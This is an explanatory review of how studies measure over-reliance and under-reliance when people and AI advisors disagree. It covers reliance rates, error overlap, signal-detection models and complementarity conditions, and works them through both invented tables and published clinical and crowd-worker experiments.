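# Who Is Right When People and AI Advisors Disagree: Evidence from Studies of AI-Assisted Decisions

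## How the two errors are defined and counted

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors work this way in breast cancer screening, for example, and lenders in loan decisions. The hope is that the person and the AI will catch each other's mistakes.

When a person and an AI advisor disagree, the person can err by abandoning a correct judgment for wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice and keeping a wrong judgment. Researchers usually call the first error over-reliance and the second under-reliance, but they use each term for several different quantities. A reader who does not know which quantity a percentage measures can easily misjudge which error is more common.

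### One decision, eight patterns

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran the basic experiment with hotel reviews. The reviews came from a collection of 400 genuine ones and 400 that crowd workers had made up, so the researchers knew which were fake. A participant first read a review without help and marked it as genuine or fake. The screen then showed the AI's prediction, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. Each participant judged 16 reviews this way and earned 12 cents for every correct decision on top of a base payment.

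In every such trial, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, write each pattern as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The table below uses their code, with invented counts for 100 decisions on a two-option task like the hotel reviews.

| Code | First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened | Cases |
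|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | Person and AI agree, answer kept | 49 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | Person and AI agree, answer dropped | 1 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | Right answer kept against wrong advice | 6 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | *Wrong switch* | 4 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | Right switch to the AI's answer | 10 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | *Wrong refusal* | 15 |
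| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | Shared mistake, corrected | 1 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Shared mistake, kept | 14 |

A wrong switch is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. A wrong refusal, in which the person kept a wrong answer when the AI's was right, is under-reliance in the strict sense. In the invented example, the person was right at first in 60 cases, the AI was right in 75, and they disagreed in 35.

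The code loses some detail when there are more than two options. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) gave 46 participants lists of symptoms and asked whether each fictitious patient had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. In a task like this, a participant can answer influenza and the AI dengue when the patient has a cold. The participant will then be wrong whether or not they switch to the AI's answer. A participant who started out right can also switch to a third disease that the AI didn't suggest. That case is coded 100 even though the participant didn't adopt the AI's advice.

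### Two rates from the eight patterns

Schemmer and colleagues reduce the patterns to two rates, and they compute both only over cases in which exactly one of the two parties was right at first. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was first wrong and the AI right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept the first answer, among those where the person was first right and the AI wrong. For the invented table:

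RAIR = N011 / (N011 + N010) = 10 / 25 = 40%

RSR = N101 / (N101 + N100) = 6 / 10 = 60%

The rate of wrong refusals is 100 percent minus RAIR, or 60 percent here, and the rate of wrong switches is 100 percent minus RSR, or 40 percent here. A flawless judge would score 100 percent on both RAIR and RSR. Schemmer and colleagues regard that as a theoretical goal, since some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn to spot.

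Neither rate means much alone. The invented person went over to the AI in 40 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right and also in 40 percent of those where it was wrong. A weighted coin that came up "switch" four times in ten would have done as well. What this person lacks is discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice, which is separate from a general willingness to take advice. A more willing person raises RAIR and lowers RSR; only better discrimination can raise both. Simple arithmetic gives a rough check. If RAIR and RSR add up to 100 percent, switching had nothing to do with who was right, and any excess over 100 is discrimination. (Some of that excess may come from people knowing when their own answer is shaky, and not from any insight into the AI.)

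In the hotel experiment, the group that saw only the AI's advice had a RAIR of 29.59 percent and an RSR of 71.87 percent. These participants switched to the AI's answer in about 30 percent of the cases where it was right and 28 percent of those where it was wrong, so they seem mostly to have kept their first answers. That makes it hard to accept Schemmer and colleagues' view that the high RSR is a sign that participants could tell when the advice was wrong. A second group, which also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction, had a RAIR of 38.87 percent and an RSR of 69.45 percent. This group switched in about 39 percent of the cases where the AI was right and 31 percent of those where it was wrong, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad, though not a lot.

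In the disease experiment, participants worked with two AI models, one built on equal numbers of cases of each disease and one built mostly on dengue cases. With the balanced model, average RAIR was 55 percent and average RSR was 58 percent. With the unbalanced model, RSR rose to 75 percent but RAIR fell to 12 percent, for a sum of 87. Participants using the unbalanced model switched to the AI's answer in a quarter of the cases where they had been right and the AI wrong, but in only about an eighth of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI right.

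### How the denominator changes the headline

The invented table contains four wrong switches. The "over-reliance" rate depends on what a researcher divides them by and whether the researcher counts other cases with them.

| Numerator | Denominator | "Over-reliance" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong switches | all 100 cases | 4% |
| 4 wrong switches | 60 cases where the person was first right | 7% |
| 4 wrong switches | 35 cases of disagreement | 11% |
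| 4 wrong switches | 25 cases of wrong advice | 16% |
| 4 wrong switches | 10 cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 40% |
| 18 final answers that match wrong advice | 25 cases of wrong advice | 72% |

All six figures are calculated correctly, but only the 40 percent figure measures how often a person who is right gives way to an AI that is wrong. The smaller figures also depend on how accurate the person and the AI are. For example, a rate calculated over all cases falls whenever the AI improves, even if the person gives way as readily as before.

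The 72 percent is a common measure of over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that the person ended up following (18 of 25). In 14 of those 18 cases, the person had already made the same mistake without help. If the person had never looked at the advice, 15 of the 25 final answers would still have matched the AI's wrong recommendation, and the researcher would have reported 60 percent over-reliance.

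This choice can reverse a study's conclusion. The matching measure of under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that people end up rejecting, which in the table is 16 of 75, or 21 percent. On that pair of measures, over-reliance looks like the bigger problem, at 72 percent against 21. On the strict pair, wrong refusals have a higher rate than wrong switches, at 60 percent against 40, and also outnumber them by 15 to 4. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Yet the usual analysis traces most of their lost accuracy to wrong advice that they accepted. The invented table shows the same pattern. Final accuracy is 66 percent, between the person's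 60 and the AI's 75, and accepted wrong advice accounts for 18 of the 34 final errors.

For example, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players were put into teams, each with two AI agents. The players agreed on an answer before they saw what the agents proposed. Reported over-reliance was 1.7 percent of all cases in which the team was right at first, including those in which neither agent said anything misleading. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, the figure rose above 10 percent. Reported under-reliance was 3.9 percent overall and 64.5 percent when one of the two agents repeated the team's own wrong answer. The change in denominator explains only part of that last increase, since a team probably does become more stubborn when an agent repeats its mistake.

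The eight patterns are also harder to apply when there are two advisors, because one can agree with the team while the other disagrees. On one question, a team correctly answered nitrogen. One advisor then proposed carbon with 93 percent confidence, the other proposed nitrogen with 87 percent, and the team kept its answer.

Cabitza and colleagues also divide by all cases, but they count successes. Their "appropriate reliance" score counts all cases of patterns 011, 101 and 001, plus cases of pattern 111 in which the person's confidence rose after the advice and cases of pattern 000 in which it fell. Across six simulated diagnostic settings with more than 300 medical professionals, the pooled score was 0.28, which they class as poor. On the invented table, the first three patterns contribute 17 cases, and another 63 count only if confidence changed in the required direction. The same set of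 answers could therefore score anywhere from 0.17 to 0.80, or from "insufficient" to "excellent" on their scale. In their own studies, the AI contradicted the clinician's first opinion in only 27 percent of cases. A low score is thus weak evidence that clinicians handled disagreements badly.

### Why the first answer matters

If a participant and the AI both mark a review as fake, and the participant's final answer is also fake, the record is the same whether the participant relied on the advice or ignored it. Guo and colleagues therefore define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own initial answer. In the invented table, this is 14 of 35, or 40 percent. Other researchers call this measure the "switch fraction". The "agreement fraction", the share of all final answers that match the AI's, is 77 percent, mostly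 because participants and the AI already agreed.

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases of agreement for the same reason. They also exclude the rare cases in which the person and the AI initially agreed but the final answer differs, because such a change is hardly reliance on either one. There is also a moral difference between a physician who abandons a correct cancer diagnosis on an AI's advice and one who would have missed the cancer anyway, even though both patients receive the same wrong result.

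In an experiment that doesn't record first answers, the researcher has only the last two digits of each code, so patterns 100 and 000 merge into "followed wrong advice". The table's 18 such cases might then include anywhere from 0 to 18 wrong switches, and the data couldn't show how many. A comparison group that works without AI helps somewhat. On the 25 cases of wrong advice, unaided people would get 10 right and advised people 7, a net loss of 3 correct answers. But that figure combines four wrong switches with one case in which a person corrected a mistake they had shared with the AI, and it doesn't show what happened in any individual decision. People who see the advice first may also never form their own answer.

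### Advice from people and from machines

Psychologists worked out the answer-first procedure to study advice between humans. In what they call the judge-advisor system, a "judge" makes an estimate, hears an advisor's estimate, and may then revise. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who estimates the distance between two cities at 400 kilometres, is told 600 and settles on 478 has moved 78 of the 200 kilometres towards the advice, a weight of 0.39. A 2022 meta-analysis of 346 results from 129 independent data sets, with 17,296 participants, found that same average weight, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. If two independent estimates are about equally good, simple averaging would give the advice a weight of 0.50, so people generally give their own estimates too much weight. The average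 was 0.48 when the experimenter described the advisor in terms that suggested high quality. The true overall average may be lower than 0.39, because the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias.

The formula for the weight of advice doesn't include the correct answer. It measures only how willing a judge is to take advice, so a judge who takes 39 percent of all advice, good or bad, can get the same score as one who takes all of the good advice and little of the bad. The distinction between the two errors came from research on automation. As Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished in 1997 between misuse of automation, meaning too much reliance, and disuse, meaning too little. Cabitza and colleagues still use those two words for patterns 100 and 010. Studies of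 AI advice combined the psychologists' procedure with this attention to both kinds of error.

### Appropriate reliance and complementarity

Most researchers define appropriate reliance case by case, as following advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgment when the advice is wrong. This standard can only be applied in hindsight. Schemmer and colleagues discuss an example from earlier automation research in which a machine is right 99 percent of the time and a person 50 percent. A sensible person would always follow the machine, even though it would be wrong one time in a hundred. If the person's own initial judgment was right on such an occasion, the researcher would record a wrong switch, though the person had no reason to act differently. Wrong switches are therefore bad outcomes, but how many were also bad decisions depends on what the person could have known.

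Complementarity applies to the whole series of decisions and means that person and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Schemmer and colleagues use this to test whether reliance was appropriate. Taken literally, the test gives an odd result in the 99 percent example, because a person who always follows the AI only matches its accuracy and so fails. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only tasks in which a good part of the AI's errors are systematic, so that a person has some chance of recognising them.

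The eight patterns show that complementarity has two conditions, if we ignore the few cases in which someone departs from an answer they shared with the AI. The final decisions beat the person alone if right switches outnumber wrong switches, and they beat the AI alone if right answers kept against wrong advice outnumber wrong refusals. The invented person meets the first condition (10 right switches to 4 wrong ones) but not the second (6 right answers kept to 15 wrong refusals). When the AI is strong, the second condition is harder to meet than the first, because the person has few chances to correct the AI and many chances to wrongly refuse its advice.

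Guo and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts. Their benchmark is a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and picks the better one as well as the information allows. If we generously assume that the information always shows who is right, this ideal chooser reaches 85 percent in the invented table, since both parties are wrong in the other 15 cases. If the chooser can side with the AI in only 14 of the 35 disagreements, as often as the actual person did, it reaches 74 percent by picking those 14 perfectly. The 11 points between 85 and 74 are the loss from relying too little on the AI, and the 8 points between 74 and the actual 66 are the loss from poor discrimination. The split is useful because the two losses have different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is may correct a wrong general belief about it, but it does little for someone who cannot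 tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

The hotel participants did not reach complementarity. Those with bare advice were right in 55.5 percent of their first answers and 53.9 percent of their final ones. The classifier behind the advice was 86 percent accurate on its data, but the researchers had picked equal numbers of its right and wrong predictions, so the advice participants saw was right only half the time. Schemmer and colleagues call the low RAIR a severe case of under-reliance. That is true in the narrow sense, but participants had reason to distrust this particular advice. The trivia teams, by contrast, improved from 42.8 percent in their first answers to 81.7 percent in their final ones, above the 77.6 percent they would have scored by choosing perfectly between their two agents. Guo and colleagues cite many experiments in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI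 alone.

### How little studies agree on measures

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, measured appropriate reliance. All 22 measured behaviour and did not rely only on questionnaires. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which uses only the advice and the final answer. Ten followed Schemmer and colleagues. The other two took the "dominance" view, which sorts all eight patterns by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

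The schemes give the same patterns conflicting labels. A right switch, pattern 011, is "appropriate reliance" in the first scheme, "correct AI reliance" in the second and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. A shared mistake that the person keeps, pattern 000, is over-reliance in the first scheme, but the second does not count it. The review's own formula for over-reliance divides wrong switches by all initial disagreements, which gives the 11 percent row in the table of denominators above.

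Researchers do not give the two errors equal attention. Of the 22 experiments, thirteen reported a measure called over-reliance and eight reported one called under-reliance, while ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine reported relative self-reliance (RSR). The most common measure, used in 16 experiments, was the accuracy of the final decision, which is not enough to calculate the rate of either error. Procedures varied less, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected a first answer before showing the advice. Twenty experiments used lay participants, mostly crowd workers, so most of the evidence is about people with little experience of the task.

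These measures all assume a single recommendation, a fixed moment of decision and a known correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with chatbots often lack all three. A user may keep one paragraph of a reply and discard the next, or let an early suggestion shape a question asked ten minutes later. They propose other measures for such cases, such as how much text changes between a user's draft and the final version, and whether the user reached their goal. They also describe a case that fits none of the eight patterns, in which a user finds a chatbot's argument for one option convincing and then chooses the other.

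## What accuracy alone predicts about who is right in a disagreement

An AI that is right in 80 percent of all cases is not necessarily right in 80 percent of its disagreements with a person, because its accuracy also counts the cases where both are right and so agree. If the person is right in 70 percent of cases and there are only two possible answers, the AI could be right in 60 to 100 percent of the disagreements, depending on how often the two make the same mistakes.

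### From two accuracies to one share

Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the accuracy of the person's first answers, and D the share of cases in which exactly one of the two is right. Cases where both are right or both are wrong count equally towards a and h, so the gap between the accuracies must come from the remaining cases. The cases where only the AI is right therefore exceed those where only the person is right by a − h, and the two groups add up to D. It follows that:

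Only the AI right = (D + a − h) / 2

Only the person right = (D − a + h) / 2

Dividing the first line by D gives the AI's share of the cases in which one party is right:

AI's share = 1/2 + (a − h) / (2D)

The table applies the formula to 100 cases with a = 0.80 and h = 0.70.

| How the errors fall | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | Both wrong | D | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
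| Never on the same case | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 60% |
| Independently | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 0.38 | 63% |
| With more overlap | 65 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0.20 | 75% |
| AI errs only where the person does | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0.10 | 100% |

If an AI is right in 80% of cases and a person in 70%, and their errors are independent, only the AI is right in 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% of cases and only the person in 0.70 × 0.20 = 14%. The person is then right in more than a third of the disagreements, although the AI is more accurate overall. Out of 100 cases, the person is also right in 56 of the 80 the AI gets right, so these cause no disagreement, while 14 of the AI's 20 mistakes are on cases the person gets right.

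The effect of an accuracy gap depends on how often the person and the AI disagree (D). If they are equally accurate, they are right equally often when they disagree, whatever their level of accuracy. When both are highly accurate, they rarely disagree, so the same gap has a larger effect. For example, if the AI is 99 percent accurate, the person is 89 percent accurate and their errors are independent, the AI is right in 92 percent of their disagreements.

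A person who knows only that the AI is 80 percent accurate and that they are 70 percent accurate should side with the AI every time. If their errors are independent of the AI's, they will never reject correct advice, but they will switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 14 of every 100 cases. To do better, they need information about the particular case.

### Why shared errors matter

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write the same two groups in terms of overlap. Let C be the share of cases in which both parties are wrong, minus the share that independence would predict:

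Only the AI right = a(1 − h) − C

Only the person right = h(1 − a) − C

In the table's third row, C is 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09, so overlap removes nine cases per hundred from each group. This leaves the AI with 15 of its 24 cases and the person with 5 of 14, which raises the stronger party's share.

Overlap in errors also limits how much a person and an AI can gain from each other. Someone who always picked the right party in a disagreement would beat the more accurate party by the share of cases that only the less accurate one gets right, which is 14 percentage points with independent errors and 5 with the greater overlap. Overlap also makes agreement less reassuring. On a two-option question, an answer that both parties give is wrong 10 percent of the time with independent errors (6 of 62) and 19 percent of the time with the greater overlap (15 of 80).

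On questions from AI-safety tasks, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and an AI model's, where 0 would mean no association. The errors of two AI models had a correlation of 0.60. With the accuracies in the table, a correlation of 0.41 would put the AI's share at about 72 percent.

Errors overlap partly because some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Differences in difficulty alone can produce this kind of overlap. Suppose, for example, that half of all cases are easy, with the AI 98 percent accurate and the person 95 percent, and half are hard, with accuracies of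 62 and 45 percent. The averages are still 80 and 70 percent. Even if the errors are independent within each half, both parties are wrong in 10.5 percent of all cases instead of 6, and the share of disagreements in which the AI is right rises from 63 to 67 percent. Nearly nine in ten disagreements come from the hard half. Language models may also pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead people, since they learn from text that people wrote.

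When both parties are very accurate, overlap in their errors has less effect on who is right when they disagree. In a hypothetical hospital audit that Amoei and colleagues describe, the clinician is wrong in 9.5 percent of cases, the model in 7.5 percent and both in 1.5 percent, about twice what independence predicts. The AI is right in 57 percent of disagreements, compared with 56 percent if the errors were independent. But the overlap roughly doubles the number of mistakes that no disagreement will reveal. Overlap is also hard to measure. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the independent rate. At these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 percent of audits with 20,000.

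Overlap also changes once the parties see each other's answers. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3 percent when it answered first. The accuracies and D used in the formula must therefore come from answers that each party gave alone.

The same problem arises when people and AI systems give numbers instead of choosing an option. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a person who knows exactly how an AI's forecasts relate to the truth can benefit from any new information in them. A person who is unsure of the AI's quality, and wants a guarantee of doing no worse, needs more than that. If the two parties' errors are unrelated or tend in opposite directions, it is enough that the AI's forecasts have some minimum positive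 relation to the truth. If the errors tend in the same direction, the condition is

γ < δ × v

where γ is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that the person considers possible, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's own forecast that is noise. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI or the worse the person must be before the advice is safe to use. Byun and Wilder measured error correlations of 0.96 on general forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. (The 0.96 may be partly mechanical, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.) On the forecasting questions, adding the AI's forecasts by their cautious rule did not improve on the human forecasts.

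People may also misjudge how much a recommendation adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker who treats advice as new evidence even when it rests on facts they already have. For example, a doctor who has read a blood test might count it twice if an AI used the same test to make its recommendation. In the model, when the evidence overlaps moderately, advice from a weak AI makes such a doctor's decisions worse, even though the advice is informative. When the overlap is high, either the doctor alone or the AI alone always does better than the doctor with advice.

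### Questions with more than two options

When there are more than two options, as in the disease experiment, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. The formula still gives how often the AI is right when exactly one of them is right, but the AI is right in a smaller share of all disagreements.

If the independent case has four options and mistakes fall at random on the three wrong ones, the person and the AI will disagree in 4 of the 6 cases in which both are wrong. That makes 42 disagreements in all. The AI is right in 57 percent of them, the person in 33 percent and neither in 10 percent.

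Real mistakes are less random, because the person and the AI can both choose the same tempting wrong answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on 952 items, only the AI was right in 27.9 percent, only the person in 8.9 percent and neither in 22.2 percent. When exactly one of them was right, it was the AI 76 percent of the time. If their answers had differed every time both were wrong, the AI would have been right in only 47 percent of disagreements.

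The paper treats the 22.2 percent as the minimum for any combination of person and AI. That is true of any rule that chooses between their two answers. But Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a person and an AI who exchange information may settle on an option that neither proposed at first.

### Following advice as signal detection

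The arithmetic so far says who is right, not what the person does about it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, model the response with signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell a signal from noise from how readily the observer reports one. In a disagreement, the person forms some impression of whether the AI is right and follows it if the impression is strong enough. Let r be the rate of following right advice, which is RAIR, and w the rate of following wrong advice, which is 100 percent minus RSR. Then:

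Discrimination: d′ = z(r) − z(w)

Reluctance: c = −[z(r) + z(w)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell right advice from wrong. A positive c means the person tends to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

Berger and colleagues assume independent errors and assume that nobody drops an answer the AI shares. The accuracy of the final decisions is then:

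Team accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − w) + (1 − h)ar

The three terms are the cases where both are right, those where the person rightly keeps the first answer, and those where the person rightly switches. A version that doesn't need independence is:

Team accuracy = h + r × (only the AI right) − w × (only the person right)

The next table uses the independent case, with a = 0.80 and h = 0.70. Errors are per 100 decisions.

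| d′ | Attitude to advice | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Wrong refusals | Wrong switches | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | neutral | 50% | 50% | 12.0 | 7.0 | 75.0% |
| 0 | willing | 90% | 90% | 2.4 | 12.6 | 79.0% |
| 1 | reluctant (c = 1) | 31% | 7% | 16.6 | 0.9 | 76.5% |
| 1 | neutral (c = 0) | 69% | 31% | 7.4 | 4.3 | 82.3% |
| 1 | willing (c = −1) | 93% | 69% | 1.6 | 9.7 | 82.7% |
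| 2 | neutral (c = 0) | 84% | 16% | 3.8 | 2.2 | 88.0% |

If people cannot tell right advice from wrong, being more willing to switch prevents wrong refusals but adds wrong switches. Accuracy rises here because the AI is more accurate than the person, but it cannot exceed the AI's own 80 percent, and it would fall if the person were more accurate. At a d′ of 1, going from neutral to willing prevents 5.8 wrong refusals and adds 5.4 wrong switches, for almost no net gain. Raising d′ to 2 reduces both kinds of error.

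How much a given level of discrimination helps depends on how much errors overlap. With the greater overlap from the first table (D = 0.20), the neutral person with a d′ of 1 reaches only 78.8 percent, which is below the AI's accuracy, although the same person with the same d′ beat the AI when errors were independent.

Discrimination may be even weaker in practice. Berger and colleagues report averages from ten datasets that imply a d′ of about 0.4. At that level, the best policy in the independent example is to follow the AI in about nine out of ten disagreements, which yields 80.4 percent accuracy.

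Their data also show that independence doesn't hold. They checked how other people had answered the disputed cases without AI help. If independence held, those people would have been equally accurate whichever party was right, but they were right in 71 percent of the disputes where the AI was right and 47 percent of those where it was wrong. The AI's mistakes therefore tended to fall on cases that people find hard. The model still did well at its main job, predicting whether a person with advice would do better or worse than a procedure in which a second person breaks ties. It was right in 37 of 41 comparisons.

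How well people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones depends partly on the AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisors that were all 66 percent accurate but differed in how well their stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. People gained more from the advisors whose confidence was more informative.

### How well could anyone have chosen?

A low d′ may mean that a person overlooked useful clues or that there were none. The rational benchmark of Guo and colleagues helps distinguish these cases because it measures how well a decision-maker could do with the available information. They compare it with a baseline, the result of always following the better party. The difference is the most that combining the two parties' judgments can add.

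The method splits a person's shortfall into two parts by ranking the disagreements by the AI's expected advantage. The rational decision-maker then follows the AI in the most favourable cases, but only as often as the real person did. The performance lost under this limit is the reliance loss, which comes from relying on the AI too much or too little. The rest of the shortfall is the discrimination loss.

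Suppose, in the independent example, that an impression with a d′ of 1 contains all the available information. The baseline is 80 percent and the benchmark is 83.2 percent, which requires following the AI in 73 percent of disagreements. The reluctant person in the table uses the impression well but follows the AI in only 22 percent of disagreements, so the whole 6.7-point shortfall is reliance loss. Another person who follows the AI in exactly 73 percent of disagreements, but chooses them at random, reaches 77.3 percent, and the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. The two are about equally accurate, but following more advice could raise the first person's accuracy to 83.2 percent and the second person's to at most 80 percent, the AI's own accuracy.

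Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, so people could add little to the AI's judgments. In another, on law-school admission questions, the original researchers had attributed the lack of benefit from explanations to over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused little of their loss, most of which came from poor discrimination. In the third, on predicting re-arrest, participants who committed to a first answer had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

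These discrimination losses are probably overestimated, because almost every case in such experiments is unique and a benchmark calculated case by case in effect gives the rational decision-maker the answers. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the analysis with similar cases grouped together, and they reached the same conclusions.

### When the pair beats both parties

The condition for beating the AI alone, that right answers kept against wrong advice outnumber wrong refusals, can also be written in terms of rates:

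(1 − w) / (1 − r) > (only the AI right) / (only the person right)

The left side is the person's selectivity, which is how many times as likely they are to reject wrong advice as right advice. With accuracies of 80 and 70 percent, the person needs a selectivity above 1.7 if errors are independent and above 3 if D is 0.20.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that, if people never change an answer the AI shares, a team achieves complementarity (beats both the person and the AI alone) exactly when two conditions hold. People must make more right overrides than wrong ones (the selectivity condition) and more right switches than wrong ones. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the selectivity condition is enough, since a team that beats the AI then beats the person too. When people do change shared answers, the surplus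 of right over wrong decisions, for overrides and for switches, must exceed the number of shared right answers they abandon minus the number of shared mistakes they correct.

Campagner and colleagues counted all eight patterns in seven clinical studies, so the assumptions can be tested. The figures below are calculated from their counts.

| Task | Shared errors, as a multiple of the independent rate | Shared answers that clinicians changed | Selectivity needed | Selectivity shown | Complementarity |
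|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 1.1 | 1% | 1.27 | 1.08 | no |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 1.6 | under 1% | 2.08 | 1.45 | no |
| Spinal X-rays | 1.0 | 14% | 0.94 | 4.70 | yes |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 1.6 | 2% | 2.11 | 1.34 | no |
| Small-bowel lesions | 2.4 | under 1% | 1.35 | 1.29 | no |
| Ulcerative colitis | 1.6 | 2% | 0.82 | 1.17 | yes |
| Colorectal lesions | 2.1 | 5% | 0.72 | 2.74 | yes |

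Independence is a poor assumption in five of the seven studies. Five studies used simulated advice, so some of the overlap may reflect how the researchers composed that advice. The assumption that people keep shared answers does better and fails badly only for the spinal X-rays, the smallest study, with 288 decisions.

All seven groups of clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but only three also beat the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest a different explanation. Clinicians in those four studies had hardly stopped correcting the AI, since they kept a right first answer against wrong advice about 85 percent of the time or more. They also refused most of the right advice, and they had to be more selective to beat a stronger AI. The colitis group was less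 selective than three of the groups that failed, but it succeeded because its AI was less accurate than the clinicians.

Complementarity is only a relative standard, as Ferrario and colleagues note, and two poor judges can meet it. It can also be measured only once the right answers are known, so no one can use it to decide whether to believe the person or the AI in a given case.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining judgments, such as siding with whoever is more confident, will in some situations do worse than the least accurate party, unless it practically always defers to the same one. The proof applies to rules that turn the parties' stated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, and it assumes those probabilities are accurate on average.

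A disagreement changes how likely a confident answer is to be right. Suppose an AI is 95 percent confident in each of 100 answers and is right in 95 of them. A person agrees with 94 of the right answers and disputes the remaining six answers. The AI is right in only one of the six disputes, even though its confidence was accurate across all 100 answers. A guarantee about who is right in a disagreement requires either independent judgments or data on how both parties perform on the same cases. The exception is when one party is completely certain, because a party whose probabilities are accurate is never wrong when certain. One party can therefore safely make all the decisions while the other steps in only when it is certain of a mistake.

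## Studies that compare people's and AI's answers before either sees the other's

The formula for who is right in a disagreement requires answers that the person and the AI each gave alone. Several research teams have collected such answers by giving the same cases to people and AI systems separately. Because nobody in these comparisons takes or refuses advice, the results can show only how often people could have made each error, not how often they would make it. A person could wrongly refuse advice in the cases that only the AI gets right, or wrongly switch to the AI's answer in the cases that only the person gets right.

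### Two large comparisons

Shi and colleagues asked paid online raters and AI models 3,957 questions from eight datasets. A committee of three raters answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The committees were right on 62.5 percent of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3 percent. Only the committee was right on 12.7 percent, and only Claude was right on 15.5 percent, so when exactly one of them was right, it was Claude 55 percent of the time. In the same comparison with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, only the committee was right on 13.2 percent and only Gemini on 14.2 percent, so when exactly one was right, it was Gemini 52 percent of the time.

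This near-tie is largely due to the choice of datasets. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks on which people and models could both contribute, so they included a dataset only if a screening model scored below 70 percent on a sample of it. They rejected datasets most often because the model scored too high. On one rejected dataset, about hidden flaws in computer code, the model was right 95.8 percent of the time, so people could have been right when the model was wrong on at most 4.2 percent of the items. Leaving out such datasets removes disagreements in which the AI would mostly have been right, unless people do about as well as the AI on them.

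The results behind the average also vary widely. The published accuracies imply that on 511 questions about whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, the committee alone was right 51 times and Sonnet alone 18 times. On 58 questions about bias and fairness, Sonnet alone was right 31 times and the committee alone 4 times. Some of the answers counted as right are also debatable. In one dataset of 800 questions, raters chose the better of two chatbot replies, and the "right" answer was the reply that the original user had preferred. The raters did not see the earlier conversation, which may have shaped that preference.

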